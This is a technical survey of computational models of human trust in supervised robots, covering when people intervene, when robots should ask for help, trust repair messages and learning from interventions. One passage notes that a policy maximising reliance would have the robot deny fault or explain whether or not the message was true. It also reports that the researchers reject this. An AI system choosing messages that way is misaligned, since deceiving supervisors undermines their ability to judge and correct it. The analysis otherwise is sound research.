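The model is an input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) in which trust is either high or low. The Baum-Welch algorithm fits it by starting from guessed probabilities and calculating how likely trust was to be high at each attempt. It then re-estimates the probabilities from the result and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing. Unlike Xu's method for OPTIMo, it considers all possible sequences of high and low trust. Since the fitting uses no trust ratings, "high trust" is just a label for the level at which people rely on the robot more.

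The estimated probability that a person started with high trust was 0.82. On hard objects, people let the robot carry on with probability 0.94 if their trust was high and 0.43 if it was low. On easy objects, the probabilities were 1 and 0.97, so people's choices there give almost no information about their trust.

The next table gives the probability that trust is high after each event, with the standard error in brackets.

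| Event | Easy, trust was high | Easy, trust was low | Hard, trust was high | Hard, trust was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 (0.04) | 0 (0.09) | 1 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Robot fails or supervisor intervenes | 0.29 (0.19) | 0 (0.56) | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| Robot asks for help | 1 (0.11) | 0 (0.34) | 1 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.17) |

In this model, success repairs low trust only if the object was hard. If that were also true of the table-clearing arm, moving the easy bottles first would not repair the trust of a person who distrusted it. Asking for help with a hard object may also repair trust. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava attribute this to people seeing the robot as cautious.

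### Two hard objects in a row

Suppose the robot's belief that trust is high is 0.82 and it reaches for a hard object without asking. The predicted chance of an intervention is:

$$1 - (0.82 \times 0.94 + 0.18 \times 0.43) = 0.15$$

If the supervisor lets the robot carry on, the belief that trust is high rises to 0.82 × 0.94 / 0.85 = 0.91. If the robot then fails, the trust dynamics lower this belief to 0.91 × 0.67 + 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.62, and the predicted chance of an intervention on the next hard object is 0.25.

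These steps follow the usual Bayesian filter. The update that Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava print, and use for planning, leaves out the reweighting by the supervisor's choice:

$$b_{t+1} = P(\text{high} \mid \text{high}, e_t)\,b_t + P(\text{high} \mid \text{low}, e_t)\,(1 - b_t)$$

Here b is the belief that trust is high, and e is the object's difficulty, the robot's action and the outcome. An intervention counts as a bad experience, so it has the same effect as a failure. The table compares the two methods after one attempt at a hard object, starting from a belief of 0.82. The brackets show the predicted chance of an intervention on the next hard object.

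| What happened | Full filter | Printed update |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor relied, robot succeeded | 0.97 (8%) | 0.94 (9%) |
| Supervisor relied, robot failed | 0.62 (25%) | 0.57 (28%) |
| Supervisor intervened | 0.30 (42%) | 0.57 (28%) |

The two methods give nearly the same results unless the supervisor intervenes. An intervention is evidence that trust was probably already low, and the full filter includes that evidence, while the printed update includes only the damage the intervention itself might do to trust. A robot that uses the printed update will tend to expect the same person's next intervention later than it comes.

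### How firm the estimates are

Most of the large standard errors are for estimates at the low level of trust, which people seldom reached. The largest, 0.56, is for a failure with an easy object when trust was already low. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1, an error that large means the data provide almost no information about its value. This is not surprising, because the 33 people together would have seen only about 37 failures with easy objects. The method used to calculate the errors is also unreliable for estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which several of these are.

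The estimate for asking is also weak. The estimated chance that a request repairs trust is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true value could easily be zero. The estimate for a failure or an intervention is almost the same, at 0.12, though nobody would expect either to repair trust.

Because the model counts interventions as bad experiences, it cannot separate their effect on trust from the effect of failures. Judging by the rates in the experiment, people interrupted about 120 attempts at hard objects and watched about 135 fail, so the robot had not failed in nearly half of the bad experiences with hard objects. The estimated one-in-three chance of losing high trust is therefore an average over interventions and failures.

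An earlier version of the study shows which estimates hold in a different sample. In *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2023), Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava fitted the same kind of model to data from nine people, using a robot that collected 83 percent of hard objects.

| | 2023 (9 people) | 2024 (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on a hard attempt, high trust | 0.95 | 0.94 |
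| Relies on a hard attempt, low trust | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Hard success repairs low trust | 1 | 0.64 |
| Hard failure or intervention loses high trust | 1 | 0.33 |
| Easy failure or intervention loses high trust | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Request on a hard object repairs low trust | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The trust-behaviour model barely changed between the two studies, but the trust dynamics model changed a lot. In 2023, a failure with a hard object reduced trust far more than a failure with an easy one, but in 2024 a failure with an easy object reduced it more. The robot's reliability also differed between the studies, so some of the change may be real. Still, a planner can rely more on the finding that distrustful people interrupt about half of the hard attempts than on any one account of how they came to distrust the robot.

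### The hidden state and reported trust

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava also checked whether their hidden state deserves to be called trust. Each time the robot finished a shelf, participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale from 0 to 10. For each rating, r, they took the median of the model's estimates that trust was high and fitted a curve through the medians:

$$P(\text{high trust}) = \frac{0.8849}{1 + e^{-1.184\,(r - 2.932)}}$$

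The curve rises with the rating, and they conclude that the model's estimates are "isomorphic" to reported trust. But most of the rise is between ratings of 3 and 5. The curve gives 0.46 for a rating of 3, 0.81 for 5, and 0.88 for both 7 and 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the steepest part of the curve is at the edge of the data. The estimates can help identify people with unusually low trust, but they hardly distinguish moderate trust from complete trust.

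A running score of the robot's successes and failures might have matched the ratings about as well as the model's estimates did, because both the ratings and the estimates depend on those events. The check supports calling the hidden state "trust", but it does not show that predicting interventions requires a hidden state.

### When the robot should ask

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava turned the fitted model into a POMDP by adding the points and a discount factor of 0.99. With only two levels of trust, the belief is a single number, so they could divide its range into small steps and solve the problem by value iteration. This method starts with rough guesses of each situation's value and repeatedly improves them by looking one step ahead.

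The resulting robot never asks for help with an easy object. It asks for help with a hard one unless its belief that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

A robot that thought only about the next object would use almost the same threshold. The chance that the supervisor relies is 0.43 + 0.51b, so trying and asking are worth the same number of points when:

$$1.25\,(0.43 + 0.51\,b) = 1, \qquad \text{so } b = 0.725$$

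Planning ahead therefore makes very little difference to the decision. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava estimate that when trust is low, trying a hard object repairs it with probability 0.29, compared with 0.13 for asking for help. The robot has a 32 percent chance of being left alone and succeeding, which often repairs trust, and the 0.29 also includes the small chance that trust recovers after a bad experience. They describe the robot as building trust by asking when trust is low, but these estimates suggest that it asks for a different reason. Asking is better only at preserving trust that is already high, because an attempt loses high trust about 10 percent of the time and a request never does.

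Near the threshold, these effects roughly cancel. From a belief of 0.73, the average belief rises to 0.75 after an attempt and 0.77 after a request. In the fitted model, the robot asks a distrustful supervisor for help mainly because an attempt would probably lead to an interruption, which earns no reward.

The 2023 model gave more weight to the future, but with the opposite effect. It gave 2 points for a success and −3 for a failure, which puts the break-even belief at 0.84, but the planner began trying at about 0.75. In that model, a success with a hard object was certain to restore trust, which probably made an attempt worthwhile even at a small immediate loss.

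Under the printed update, the 2024 policy is also simpler than it looks. Successes with easy objects leave the belief unchanged. After a failure or intervention with a hard object, the belief drops below 0.73, and each request for help then raises it by 13 percent of the remaining distance to 1. If the belief was 0.82 before the drop, four requests bring it back above 0.73. If earlier successes had brought it close to 1, two requests are enough. After a failure with an easy object, the robot needs seven or eight.

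So the robot behaves much like one that follows a fixed rule of asking for help with the next few hard objects after something goes wrong, then trying again. That rule requires a short memory but no trust variable. The full filter would make better use of the idea that interventions reveal trust, because the robot would respond differently to an intervention than to a failure that the supervisor had watched. Starting from a belief of 0.82, it would ask for help seven times after an intervention and three times after such a failure.

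### The test against a robot that never asks

In the second experiment, 20 new people each worked with two robots in random order, and the analysis included 18 of them. One robot used the policy above. The other chose its actions based only on the object's difficulty. Each robot faced 20 easy and 20 hard objects.

The trust-aware robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for the other robot (p = 0.0007). Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava report that it also collected more objects by itself and had fewer interruptions. They used a test meant for scores from two separate groups of people, but everyone worked with both robots, so a paired test would have suited the design better.

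The comparison robot never asked for help because attempting a hard object scored slightly more on average than asking. In the first experiment, people had interrupted 18.48 percent of the attempts at hard objects, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 point for a request. If they had interrupted just over 20 percent, the best policy that ignored trust would have been to ask for help with every hard object. That was the best such policy in 2023, when Mangalindan and colleagues compared their planner with a robot that followed it. The planner did better again, but only five people took part.

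A robot that always asked for help would probably have been a harder baseline to beat in the 2024 study. It would have scored 20 points on the hard objects without risk, and about 76 points in total. The robot that never asked had nearly the same expected score, but its actual median score was 69.

### Inferring trust or building it

The score could have risen because the robot recognised low trust and asked for help at the right moments, or because asking made people trust it more. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava did not publish a comparison, but the fitted probabilities allow a rough one.

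In the fitted model, the supervisor's trust in a robot that never asks for help is high a little over 70 percent of the time, and the robot earns about 20 points from 20 hard objects. If the robot always knew the supervisor's level of trust and asked for help only when trust was low, and people trusted it just as often as before, it would earn about 22.5 points. Perfect inference would therefore add up to about 2.5 points. If people always had high trust, a robot that never asked would earn 23.5 points, only 1 more than with perfect inference.

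Together, the two effects come to less than 4 points, but the medians differ by 15. The trust-aware robot's median of 84 is also above the 79 points that the model predicts, on average, for a robot that always has the supervisor's trust. A median can differ from an average by a few points here, because each failure scores 7 points less than a success, but most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

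Luck could be part of the explanation, since chance decided which of the robots' attempts failed. The small p-value makes it unlikely that luck produced the whole difference, but the true difference could be well below 15. People may also have interrupted the robot much more often when it never asked for help than they did in the first experiment, when it asked for help with a third of the hard objects. If so, the fitted model underestimates the benefit of asking.

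The questionnaires give some support for the second explanation. Participants filled in a 14-item trust scale before the experiment and after each robot. The average score was 44 at the start, 44.9 after the robot that never asked for help and 50.7 after the trust-aware one. The difference between the two robots was significant (p = 0.034), and the rise from the start to the trust-aware robot was just short of significant (p = 0.055).

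However, three of the 14 items are about how often the robot gives feedback, provides appropriate information and communicates with people. A robot that asks for help does more of all three, whether or not people think it is better at collecting objects. If the trust-aware robot asked for help instead of trying, it also made fewer attempts that could go wrong in front of the supervisor.

Testing two more robots would distinguish these possibilities. One would ask for help just as often but on randomly chosen hard objects, so people would get the same number of requests without the robot inferring anything. The other would follow the fixed rule described above, asking after failures and interventions. If the second robot did as well as the planner, the trust variable would be only a convenient way to derive the rule.

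### A second task that competes for attention

Supervisors in these experiments had no task besides watching the robot, but real supervisors usually have other work. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave 11 people a second task on another screen, where they had to keep the cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. The ball moved slowly in half of the trials and faster in the rest.

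People interrupted the robot 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent in the 2023 study, which had no second task. The robot was less reliable with hard objects than in 2023, which should have led to more interruptions, so divided attention is a plausible cause of the drop. But the two groups were small and contained different people.

This time trust is a continuous number, and participants rated it after every object on an 11-point scale. The model is a linear rule of the kind that Lee and Moray used:

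$$T_{t+1} = 0.92\,T_t + B_e + \text{noise}$$

B depends on the event. The rule also removes 8 percent of trust at each step, so trust rises only if B is larger than that loss, although Mangalindan and Srivastava read a positive B as meaning that the event raises trust. The last column shows the net effect for someone whose trust is 7, close to the average rating.

| Event | B | Change from a trust of 7 |
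|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | 0.76 | +0.20 |
| Success, hard object | 0.78 | +0.22 |
| Failure, easy object | −0.38 | −0.94 |
| Failure, hard object | −0.43 | −0.99 |
| Request, easy object | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Request, hard object | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Interruption | −0.12 | −0.68 |

A request for help with a hard object raises trust only if trust is below 6.5, and at 7 it makes practically no difference. A request for help with an easy object lowers most people's trust. Interruptions lower trust considerably despite their small coefficient, but less than failures do, which is a reason to code the two as separate events.

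In this model, which learned from ratings, successes with easy and hard objects raise trust equally. In the IOHMM, which was fitted to behaviour, easy successes had no effect on low trust. People may report more trust after any success but keep interrupting hard attempts until they have seen the robot complete one. If so, the IOHMM's hidden state is closer to confidence in the robot's handling of hard objects than to trust in general.

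The trust-behaviour model adds engagement with the second task, G, on a scale from 0 to 10. For hard objects, the probability that the supervisor relies on the robot is:

$$P(\text{rely}) = S(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)$$

A point of engagement has twice the weight of a point of trust in the prediction. With engagement at 8.5, a typical value, the predicted chance of an interruption is 11 percent at a trust of 7 and 18 percent at a trust of 4. If trust stays at 7 but engagement falls to 5, the chance is 33 percent. For easy objects, the chance is close to zero at all of these values.

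The robot infers engagement from how well the person tracks the ball. Poor tracking can be the result of an interruption as well as a sign that one is likely, because people have to leave the ball to interrupt the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava report that tracking performance was below 75 percent whenever people did this. Only 19 percent of engagement carries over from one trial to the next, compared with 92 percent of trust, so one bad tracking score is a weak predictor of engagement two trials later.

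The robot uses model predictive control, which means it plans five trials ahead, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. It never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks if engagement is below 5, because the supervisor is then probably watching closely and a request lets them finish with the ball before helping. At higher engagement it asks only if trust is low, and the more engaged the supervisor is, the lower trust has to be.

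In use, the robot had no trust ratings, so it estimated trust and engagement with a particle filter. The filter keeps many candidate values for these two hidden quantities and gives more weight to those that best explain what the person just did. Unlike the printed update for the two-level model, it uses each choice to rely or interrupt as evidence about trust.

Five new people worked with this robot and with one that always tried by itself, with 30 objects for each robot. The planner had a higher median score, 65.75 against 57, and fewer interruptions in total, 16 against 23. It made fewer attempts that anyone could interrupt, so some reduction in interruptions was inevitable. Most of the five scored higher with the planner, but even if all of them had, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. The experiment did not include a planner that tracked only trust or only engagement, which would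 have shown whether adding the second hidden state helped.

### Explanations, apologies and denials

A robot can ask for help before a possible failure, and it can also say something afterwards. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted an IOHMM to people's reactions to these later messages. They believe it is the first computational model of trust repair strategies.

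Their online experiment yielded usable data from 16 participants, who each handled 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. At the start of each delivery, a robot offered to help, and the participant either sent it off alone or steered it by remote control. Doing the robot's task for it is a sort of intervention, but participants made that choice before the delivery began and could not stop a robot already on its way. They also had to count coloured shapes, which stood for sorting medicine.

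The robot succeeded three times out of four. After each failure it gave one of four kinds of message:

- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as a smudge on the camera that a staff member had since cleaned
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial that blamed something else, such as nobody being there to receive the delivery

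The probability that people began with low trust was 0.94, perhaps because they had seen failures in the practice trials. At high trust, they sent the robot on every single-room delivery and 91 percent of multi-room deliveries. At low trust, they sent it on 51 percent of single-room deliveries and 46 percent of multi-room deliveries. The robot was equally reliable on both kinds, so the small preference for single rooms reflects how difficult the task looked.

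| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Participant delivers by remote control | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial was the best message for keeping trust, and the long explanation was the best for restoring it, but a failure with a long explanation restored trust only half as often as a success. Low trust also tends to last in this model. A distrustful person sends the robot to a single room about half the time. The robot succeeds on three quarters of those trips, and one success in five repairs trust, so the chance of recovery is about 8 percent per delivery.

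The ranking of the messages rests on little data. Even if everyone had always sent the robot, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the four were equally common. The model then divides these failures between high and low trust, so a difference such as 0.88 against 0.83 could come from one or two people. The robot also never failed without giving a message, so the experiment can't show that any message was better than silence.

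Each delivery came from a robot with a different name, so that no robot used more than one style of message. This puts the apology at a disadvantage, because a robot that promised to do better never made another delivery, and the next robot was just as likely to fail.

The fitted state matches reported trust more closely than in the grocery study. The curve linking the two gives a 16 percent chance of high trust for a rating of 3 out of 10, 50 percent for a 5 and 89 percent for an 8. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues first averaged both measures over groups of three trials, which smooths out the quick changes a robot would need to follow.

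Other experiments had conflicting results on denial. In a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or had acted without integrity. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifying a mistake, promising to improve and denying the mistake all worked in a game with a robot. The way people played that game also showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. A message might likewise keep people relying on a robot while making them like it less, and a model fitted only to their choices would not capture this.

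Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, offer a reason for such disagreements. They treat trust repair as persuasion and apply a theory from social psychology in which persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think through an informative message, and the change in trust should last. On the peripheral route, they take an apology or another emotional appeal at face value, and the effect should soon fade. Repeating a message should strengthen central-route repair and weaken peripheral-route repair.

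Mangalindan and colleagues class the explanations as central and the other two messages as peripheral, but for Pak and Rovira the route also depends on the person. Someone busy counting medicine may not think through even a detailed explanation. The IOHMM also gives a message the same effect every time, so it cannot represent a tenth apology that works less well than the first. Researchers could test this prediction by adding the number of earlier apologies as an input, but they would need far more than 16 participants.

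Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues plan to develop a policy that chooses messages as trust changes. Given the estimates, a policy that maximised reliance would deny fault when trust is high and explain at length when trust is low, whether or not either message was true. The researchers reject denial when the robot is at fault, so the policy would need a constraint that limits it to honest messages.

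Maximising points would call for a different plan again. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it by remote control earned 30. A robot that succeeds three times out of four earns 12.5 points on average when sent alone, less than half as much as remote control. It would have to succeed 87 percent of the time to be the better choice. People with low trust were therefore closer to the best strategy than people with high trust, and a planner that maximised only the delivery score would choose the apology after a failure, because it was the worst of the four at keeping people's trust high.

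## 2018 to 2026: several hidden states, or no trust variable

Most of the models so far give each supervisor one trust score, whatever the robot is doing. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* still did so in 2025. But the fitted grocery model implied that successes with easy objects do not make a distrustful person less likely to interrupt at a hard one, which is hard to explain with a single score. Some researchers have therefore given trust a separate value for each task, and others have added hidden states such as self-confidence and workload. Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık modelled interventions without a trust variable.

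### Trust that depends on the task

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trust earned on one task carries over to others. The team included Min Chen and David Hsu, who had worked on the table-clearing robot. In one experiment, 32 people watched a one-armed mobile robot pick up objects and find its way around a room. In another, people sat in a virtual-reality car that parked and drove itself.

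Participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot with three of them. They then watched it succeed at two tasks of one type and difficulty, or fail at both, and rated the same three tasks again. In the household experiment, trust in a task of the type they had watched differed by 0.28 points from trust in the watched task. For a task of the other type, the difference was 1.78 points.

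Success also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among people who had seen two successes in the car, ratings differed from the watched task's rating by 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 points for harder ones.

Scores on Muir's general questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as those participants had watched, which means they account for nearly 90 percent of the variation in that trust. Their correlation with trust in the other type of task was only 0.5 to 0.6, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation.

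Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is better described as a function, which gives a value for every task, than as a number. They built three versions. The first is a Gaussian process, in which the person holds an estimate of the robot's ability at every possible task and revises all of them by Bayes' rule after each success or failure. How far a revision spreads depends on the similarity, k, of two tasks:

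$$k = e^{-d^2}$$

Here d is the distance between the tasks on a map that the program learns from the data. If a first success raises the estimate for one task by 1, it raises the estimate for a task at distance 0.5 by 0.78, at distance 1 by 0.37 and at distance 2 by 0.02. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why trust spreads more readily to easy tasks. Soh and colleagues therefore started the model with a few invented past experiences, fitted to the data, so that some tasks begin with lower trust than others.

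The second version is a neural network that condenses everything the person has seen into a list of numbers, θ, and describes each task by another list, z, of the same length. Trust in the task is S(θ · z), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and S is the logistic curve. The third version is a hybrid that adds a neural correction to the Bayesian update.

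All three models represent a task by averaging numerical codes for the words in its plain-English description, so they can predict trust for tasks that nobody has rated. After a robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one fitted model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". It also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the codes don't capture what is physically possible.

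The table gives the average error in predicting trust on a scale from 0 to 1, for people and for tasks that were not in the training data.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
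| One trust score, with OPTIMo's type of update | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid cut the single score's error by 13 to 27 percent, or very roughly 0.1 to 0.4 of a point on the 7-point scale. But the single-score model was at a disadvantage because it received no information about which task the person was rating. Chen and colleagues' planner also uses one score, but converts it into a different perceived chance of success for each object. Soh and colleagues did not test a model of that kind. The models' errors show that a prediction of trust should take the task into account, but one score combined with a list of task difficulties might do this nearly as well for familiar tasks. The map has a real advantage for unfamiliar tasks, because the list would have no entries for them.

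Participants in these experiments could not intervene, so the results cannot show whether better predictions of trust would lead to better predictions of takeovers. Each participant also saw only two attempts, both with the same result, so the experiments cannot show what happens to trust in parking after a car parks well and then merges badly.

### Capability and intention

A supervisor may believe a robot can do a job and still stop it because they think it is pursuing the wrong goal. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) criticises computational models for treating trust mainly as reliability, which leaves out such cases.

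In 2019, part of the same group tested the idea on 400 people recruited online. Xie, Bodala and colleagues describe the experiment in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. A drone chose between two locations for a mission, and participants could accept its choice or give up some of their points to steer it themselves. They decided before the drone set off, so this was closer to delegation than to stopping a robot mid-task. The drone had either high or low capability, and either sought or avoided risk.

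Participants saw the results of five search missions. They then made decisions about mapping, which required the same photography skill, and about fire-fighting, which involved a similar choice between safe and risky options. After each decision they rated the drone's capability, its appetite for risk and their overall trust in it.

Judgements of capability and risk-taking carried over separately between tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability ratings changed by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Risk-taking ratings changed by 0.22 and 0.16, respectively. The difference between the two task pairs was significant for both ratings, although it was small for capability.

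Xie and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the decisions of the 200 people who believed that they were working with a robot. The effect of the drone's apparent intention depended on what the person wanted. These are the chances of letting the drone decide, calculated from the published coefficients for a typical participant who rates its capability at 0.5:

| | Drone seems cautious (0.2) | Drone seems to take risks (0.8) |
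|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the safer option | 81% | 60% |
| Person prefers the riskier option | 48% | 77% |

This pattern is hard to explain with a single trust score. In a separate regression on the same data, reported trust rose by 0.11 when the drone's apparent risk-taking rose from 0.2 to 0.8. If that increase also held for people who preferred the safer option, their trust and delegation would have moved in opposite directions. But the regression averages over all participants, so trust may have fallen among the cautious ones.

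A model with overall trust as its only predictor fitted the decisions much worse than the full model. Its Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters, was 82 points higher. Lower is better, and a gap of 10 is usually considered large. Removing only the drone's intention from the full model raised the AIC by 84 points, while removing only its capability raised it by 39. The trust score therefore mostly missed whether the drone's goal matched the person's. The trust-only model also lacked the person's own preference, which is not part of trust. Xie and colleagues compared the models only on the data they had used to fit them.

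The other 200 participants believed a human player was steering the drone, though the same software made the choices. They reported more trust than the first group but did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

### Self-confidence as a second hidden state

The 1994 rule subtracts self-confidence from trust, so it makes the same prediction for someone who is sure of both the machine and herself as for someone who is sure of neither. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) gives these two people different hidden states.

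Their 340 participants played an online game ten times, using the mouse to guide a penguin past six obstacles. Before each round they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed number between 0.7 and 1.5. The number changed after the fifth round. The assistant could help or get in the way, depending on the player's skill. After each round, participants rated their trust and self-confidence.

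In the model, trust and self-confidence are each high or low, and the next value of each depends on the present values of both. The model also takes in whether collisions and playing time have gone up or down, and the assistant's setting. It learns from people's choices and their self-confidence ratings, but not from their trust ratings. The fitted chances of switching the assistant on were:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
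|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | about 50% | 89% |

Trust has a large effect here when self-confidence is high and very little when it is low. The 1994 rule would have predicted the most reliance from people with high trust and low self-confidence.

The left-hand column may be partly an artefact. Williams, Yuh and Jain labelled as "high trust" whichever hidden state led to more reliance. When both states lead to reliance about half the time, the label has almost no basis. The fitted dynamics are also strange at low self-confidence. With the assistant at its weakest setting, the model gives a person with low trust a 99.8 percent probability of moving to high trust, whether their performance has just improved or got worse. In the raw ratings, people who reported high trust did use the assistant more.

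Given one round with the assistant on and one with it off, the model ranked them correctly 72 percent of the time. The difference between reported trust and reported self-confidence did so 58 percent of the time. This comparison favours the new model. The new model has 152 adjustable parameters, and the 72 percent comes from all 340 participants, including those whose data trained it. The formula for its belief also counts the current choice as evidence, so unless Williams, Yuh and Jain excluded that choice when predicting it, the model's input included part of what it was predicting. The difference measure had no fitted parameters and lacked the terms for habit and personal bias in Lee and Moray's equation.

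Williams, Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they cannot tell from the score which feature of their model produced the gain. They did not report a version with trust as the only hidden state, which would have been the natural way to test what self-confidence adds.

### Workload

A busy supervisor may accept a robot's actions without thinking about them. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) modelled trust and workload together in a POMDP, using data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen. A robot advised them whether to wear light armour, which took 3 seconds per building, or heavy armour, which took 7. Meeting a gunman while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70 percent of the time. It showed a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a danger reading, or both with seven thermal images.

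Akash and colleagues assumed that trust alone determines whether a person follows the advice, that workload alone determines how long they take to respond, and that neither affects the other. Adding workload therefore let the model predict response time, but could not improve its prediction of whether people followed the advice. The researchers made these assumptions to reduce the number of parameters, and concede that trust and workload may be linked.

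The trust state is almost a copy of the person's latest decision. People with high trust agreed with the advice 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust rejected it more than 99 percent of the time. A model without a trust variable that used only whether the person had agreed last time would make nearly the same predictions.

This also changes what "trust" means. In the fitted model, people were more than 91 percent likely to have high trust whenever the robot recommended heavy armour, which Akash and colleagues describe as over-trust. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so the chance of gunmen after that recommendation was 70 percent, and searching took 7 seconds on average in heavy armour and 17 in light. After a recommendation of light armour, the chance of gunmen was 30 percent, and searching in light armour took 9 seconds on average. Someone who had only the recommendation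 and wanted to save time should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. That person would have seemed to alternate between trusting and distrusting the robot, depending on what it recommended.

Akash and colleagues used the model to choose how much information to show, and tested the resulting policies on 197 new people. Showing everything produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between the extremes on both measures, so a designer could use them to trade accuracy for speed. The experiments included no policy that tracked only trust, so they do not show how much the workload estimate contributed. In the later grocery study, where people also had to follow a ball, the formula for interruptions did include engagement in that second task.

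### Intervention without a trust variable

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), short for model-based intervention learning, aims to train a robot from the occasions when people take over. It starts from the person's decision to intervene rather than their attitude towards the robot. Suppose a household robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person steps in because they expect the robot to hit the jar and because broken glass would be bad. If the jar were plastic, they might still expect the robot to hit it but let it happen.

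The rule is that people intervene when their own action looks sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\;\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - E_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

In this formula, s is the situation, a is an action the person might take, and π_h is how likely they are to choose it. Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences. The mental model, π̂, gives the probability the person assigns to each thing the robot might do next, and E averages over the robot's possible actions using these probabilities. c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability, such as 16 percent at −1, 50 percent at 0 and 98 percent at 2. Statisticians call this a probit rule.

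In MILE, the person's mental model of the robot partly fills the role that trust has in other models. In the table-clearing task, taking the glass by hand was worth 0 points, and letting the arm try was worth 12b − 9, where b is the perceived chance of success. If the effort of stepping in is worth 1 point, MILE's rule gives a probability of intervention of Φ(8 − 12b), which is 98 percent when b is 50 percent, 16 percent when b is 75 percent and under 1 percent when b is 90 percent. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 95, 50 and 14 percent. Their model derives b from a trust score, while MILE derives it from what the person expects the robot to do.

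The rule has no counterpart to trust dynamics. It uses only the current situation, so it makes the same prediction whether or not the robot has just dropped something, unless the difference is visible in the scene. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people have an accurate picture of the robot, but the newcomers who took the wine glass from a capable arm did not. As future work, Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest keeping a belief about the robot's actions and revising it by Bayes' rule, which would bring back something much like trust dynamics.

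A robot can use action probabilities in place of the values Q, which it does not know. If a person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The robot can then train two neural networks, one for how the person would act and one for the mental model, by fitting them jointly to data on when the person stepped in and what they did.

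In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other ways of learning from interventions, but the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own rule, which gave it an advantage. A test with a real person is more convincing. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole, starting with a policy that could not. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the rival methods barely improved.

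Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested MILE's intervention rule with ten people on the same task. Participants took over about 30 to 40 percent of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right 60 to 70 percent of the time. The rule predicted interventions better than this baseline and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, neither of which had a trust variable.

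The constant c has limited meaning because Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, along with the spread of the normal curve. Their settings for the block task imply a 24 percent chance that a person will intervene even when the person's own action is no better than the robot's.

### What silence tells a learning robot

A supervisor does nothing most of the time, and methods differ in how they use this inaction. HG-DAgger learns only from the interventions. IWR and Sirius treat the robot's unstopped actions as examples to copy, with various weights. RLIF gives a negative reward at each intervention and zero everywhere else. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that choosing not to intervene means the robot's action was already good enough, and MILE is designed to extract that information.

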